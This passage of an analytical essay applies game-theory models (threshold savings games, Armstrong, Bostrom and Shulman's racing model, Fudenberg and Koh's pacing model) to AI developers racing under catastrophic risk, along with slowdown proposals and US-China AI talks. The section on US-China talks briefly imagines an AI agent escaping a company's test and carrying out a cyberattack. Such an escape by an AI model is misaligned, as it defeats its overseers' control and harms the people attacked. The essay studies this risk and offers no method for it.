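A player on her own would pay at any risk above 50%. In a group of twenty facing a 60% risk, she would pay only if she were 98% sure that each of the others would pay too. Players needed less certainty in the real game, because they could watch the fund grow over ten rounds and make up for one another's shortfalls.

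The break-even risk was 50% because a fair share was half of each player's money. A company asked to give up 5% of its value to avoid losing everything would break even at a risk of 5%. On that reasoning, the 5% and 10% medians from surveys of AI researchers might justify a short delay but not one that cost a company half its value. A company that also counted the harm to everyone else would give up more.

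In a similar game, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and how they expected things to turn out. Messages did not change the behaviour of determined free riders, but they helped willing players keep paying after the fund had fallen behind. When players started with different sums, from €20 to €60, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* found that poorer players bore more than their fair share of the cost. AI developers also differ greatly in wealth, so a delay of equal length could hurt a small company far more than a large one.

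### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg studied groups that, unlike Milinski's players, did not know exactly how much they had to collect. They had found in an earlier experiment that uncertainty about the size of the loss hardly affected cooperation, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay made it collapse.

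Uncertainty about the size of the damage mostly averages out. If players know that failure will cost them between half and all of their savings, they can plan for a loss of three quarters, and a certain €20 is still better than an average of €10.

Uncertainty about the threshold weakens the connection between one person's payment and the outcome. Suppose that failure costs the players everything they have left, and that each can pay either €20 or nothing. Five have already paid. If the target is exactly €120, the sixth player loses everything by refusing. If the target could be anywhere between €70 and €170, her payment only raises the chance of success from 30% to 50%. On average she keeps

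0.5 × €20 = €10

if she pays, and

0.3 × €40 = €12

if she doesn't. She does better by refusing, and so does every other player in the same position. In this invented version, paying stops being worthwhile once the range of possible targets is more than €80 wide. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted a dividing line of this kind for their own game. Their results strongly supported the prediction, with cooperation highly sensitive to the amount of uncertainty near the line.

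*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews this research and reports that catastrophe was all but guaranteed when groups did not know where the threshold was. People still cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none, so a vague warning may be better than no warning.

AI developers are in the uncertain version of the game, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before it could cause a catastrophe, and companies define their capability thresholds differently. A developer could not use a more precise probability of extinction to determine whether the next model is the dangerous one. The experiments suggest that evidence about where the danger begins would increase cooperation more than further work on the size of the harm.

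Developers could instead agree on an artificial line, such as the simulated 32-step network attack that Anterola and colleagues proposed as a trigger for extra safeguards. Everyone can see whether a model has completed it. Players in the laboratory experiments lost their money if they missed the target, but a developer that crossed an artificial line might suffer no harm. It would need another reason to respect the line, such as a fine or the expectation that rivals would speed up in response.

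### Racing to be first

The savings game has no prize for getting ahead, but such a prize is central to the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

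A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If a rival wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0.3 would accept up to a 30% chance of disaster to win rather than let a rival win safely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might reason this way, tolerating a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seems unacceptable. Someone with that preference would regret a 10% estimate of extinction risk but would not stop because of it.

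When no team knows anyone's capability, each weighs a better chance of winning against a more dangerous victory. Cutting safety by a small amount raises the chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. With *n* teams, each already has a 1 in *n* chance of winning, so the cut also adds 1/*n* of its size to the chance that this team causes a disaster. The two effects balance when

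*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams would both choose full safety, but five would choose a level of 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster.

The table gives the chance of disaster for the same values when the teams know more, calculated from the model's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
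| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all three rows. Knowing rivals' progress can also raise the danger, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay in front. A leader with a large lead can be careful, but close races are common enough to outweigh this. Reducing enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk for five teams from 60% to 20% when none knows any team's capability.

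Adding teams can also lower the risk. If capability matters far more to winning than skimping on safety does (for example, μ = 10), and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. In that version, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

Nobody can measure μ or *e* for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that each team decides only once, that a single winner takes the prize, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. No government steps in, and the teams can't make an agreement, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects would reduce the danger.

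*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy, because the disaster appears in every player's payoff and cancels out. Suppose a rival is certain to deploy a system with a 10% chance of disaster. A developer that deploys an equally risky system first faces the same 10% and also wins the prize, so it gains however terrible the disaster would be. This argument holds only if the developer's restraint would leave the total risk unchanged. If both would otherwise deploy and each system adds its own 10% risk, holding back lowers the total from 19% to 10%, and a large enough disaster would then outweigh the prize.

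An estimate matters more when companies can respond to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Both firms race if the hazard is low, and self-interest keeps them to a safe pace if it is high. At intermediate hazard levels, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

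If the hazard is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety research, keeping to the safe pace pays both firms better than racing when

yearly hazard > (1 − *g*) × profit growth

where *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, and profit growth is the yearly rate at which each firm's profits rise when both race. If safety research moves at half speed and profits would grow by 10% a year, the break-even hazard is 5%. A firm that put the hazard at 8% would prefer that both slow down, while one that put it at 2% would prefer to race. A credible estimate could therefore change the outcome, but both firms would have to believe it. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and note that slowing down would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to society.

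They also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, which seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team decides once, so it can use information about its rivals only to judge how much caution it can drop. In the newer model, a firm that can see its rival speeding up can respond before the rival has built a large lead, so cheating is less rewarding. AI companies release new models repeatedly and watch one another closely, so the newer model is a better guide on this point. However, it has only two firms, and a group of ten would find it harder to tell who had broken an agreement and to decide how to respond.

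### Superpowers, CFC makers and AI developers

The number of actors differed greatly between the historical cases, and so did the benefit to an actor that held back alone.

| Case | Who had to hold back | Benefit to one that held back alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | Two superpowers | Large for a government that avoided a first strike, uncertain for one that disarmed |
| CFCs | 24 countries and the European Economic Community at first, and a few large producers | Large for the United States, and larger with a treaty |
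| Frontier AI | Five main American companies, their Chinese rivals and the governments of both countries | Depends on how much of the danger comes from that actor |
| Open-weight AI | Anyone who has a copy of a dangerous model | Small once copies have spread |

The Montreal Protocol shows that an agreement can work with dozens of governments. Few companies made CFCs, and every tonne of emissions that a country avoided reduced the eventual damage. Some AI dangers are similar, since a developer that stops criminals from using its model prevents some attacks even if other models remain available. Loss of control could be different, because if a single sufficiently powerful system could cause the catastrophe, caution by four out of five developers might only delay it.

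Open-weight developers make actors hard to count. They publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that other people can run and modify it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but it can run on a cluster of only a few (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove to other countries that no copy remained.

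Training is also getting cheaper. Barnett cites estimates that improved methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by between 3 and 60 times a year. At the slower rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips now would take

100,000 ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1,200

after four years, if the chips themselves did not improve. At the faster rate it would take about 28 after only two. The wide range makes any date unreliable, but at either rate many more people could eventually train such a model. For now, most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips, so governments would find a limit easier to enforce today than later. Barnett works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence and so has an interest in urgency. His point about concentration holds whatever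 one thinks of the institute's estimates of extinction.

Short leads also create pressure. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, though these figures are now old for such a fast-moving field. Abiri argues that a country gains little by giving up safety rules for an advantage that will disappear within months. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, a leader takes the most risk when a rival is close behind. Companies have also used the rivalry in lobbying. Abiri quotes OpenAI telling the American government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

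### The calls for a slowdown

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back alone. It argued that holding back alone achieves little if rivals carry on. Similarly, a player in the savings game who expects the fund to fail reasons that her €20 would be wasted. But if the other players see her refuse to contribute, they may draw the same conclusion, and their shared expectation would then cause the fund to fail.

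In September, Dario Amodei asked for a coordinated slowdown instead. Fudenberg and Koh describe his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, as a call for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down.

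The letter addresses the problem of trust more directly than another estimate would. If companies or governments could check whether a rival was training a forbidden model, they would not need to trust each other as much. In the savings game with six players and a 60% risk, paying would become worthwhile if a tool raised each player's confidence in the others from 80% to 95%, even if the estimated risk stayed the same.

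The executives' support is weaker evidence of a change in behaviour, because agreeing in public is easy. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could make a slowdown easier to sustain, but only if rivals learn enough from them to notice when a company speeds up. An evaluator who reports only to the company, or only about safety failures, would not help rivals notice a speed-up.

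Critics of the slowdown warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. The concern is reasonable, since rivals who agree to develop less can also compete less. A company can also benefit from a limit it supports, as when DuPont backed an international limit on CFCs that would create a market for its substitutes. The danger may still be real when a company profits from a rule, but the company's support is poor evidence of how large the danger is.

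In November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks. A developer three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose almost half its lead in six weeks. In the savings game, this resembles a modest early payment that the other players can see. The delay could encourage rivals to delay too, or it could let them catch up without doing so. Amodei argued that only a law could bind the whole industry, which suggests that he was not relying on rivals to delay voluntarily.

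People can support these proposals without agreeing on an estimate. Amodei argues for them because AI capabilities are advancing faster than safety research, which someone could accept whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 30%. Amodei and Musk have given fairly similar probabilities, but their companies still competed to build stronger models, so similar estimates were not enough to make them hold back together.

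The six signatories of the voluntary White House accord set dates in December for outside audits and internal controls. These measures could reveal careless work, but a company can adopt both and still train as fast as before. One signatory, Nvidia, also profits when the other five buy more chips. Like California's disclosure rules, the measures are light enough for companies to accept without deciding how likely a catastrophe is. The accord also leaves out the Chinese developers, whose progress is the usual reason American officials give for not slowing down.

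### Washington and Beijing

In late September, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington, the American and Chinese governments announced regular talks on AI. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while China's State Council called them the China–US AI Dialogue. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The quoted passages contain no probability of catastrophe and no limit on development.

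Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round of the US-China AI dialogue in September. The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網) says the governments scheduled the next round for 27 November and prepared it through their existing trade talks. A channel for reporting AI incidents could be useful even if the two sides never agree on the risk. After a cyberattack like the one on Hugging Face, one government could quickly tell the other that an AI agent had escaped from a company's test and that nobody had ordered an attack. This would reduce the danger of retaliation, but it would not slow AI development.

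The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. On 28 November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had publicly explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.

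Each country has its own reason not to let a machine start a war, much as nuclear winter gave an attacker a selfish reason to hold back. This may be why the presidents could agree on this point without a shared estimate. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war. Without such scenarios, nobody can build a risk model, and the two governments will struggle to decide which military decisions need a human and how closely involved that person must be.

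The competition continued alongside the talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes new friction over American restrictions on advanced chips ahead of the presidents' next expected meeting, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

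Export restrictions could reduce or increase the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If restrictions double the lead to 0.4, it chooses 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. But if they also make the countries more hostile, so that enmity rises to 1, it returns to 0.4. Even without added hostility, the restrictions would help only if the leader used its extra time for precautions.

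A shared estimate might matter more between the governments of the United States and China than between companies, since each government can restrain the developers in its own country. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the two countries. In their model, a player that believes the hazard is close to zero gains nothing by slowing down, even if its rival is ready to do the same. Trump has dismissed the danger of extinction, so a Chinese offer to slow down because of that danger would probably not have persuaded him.
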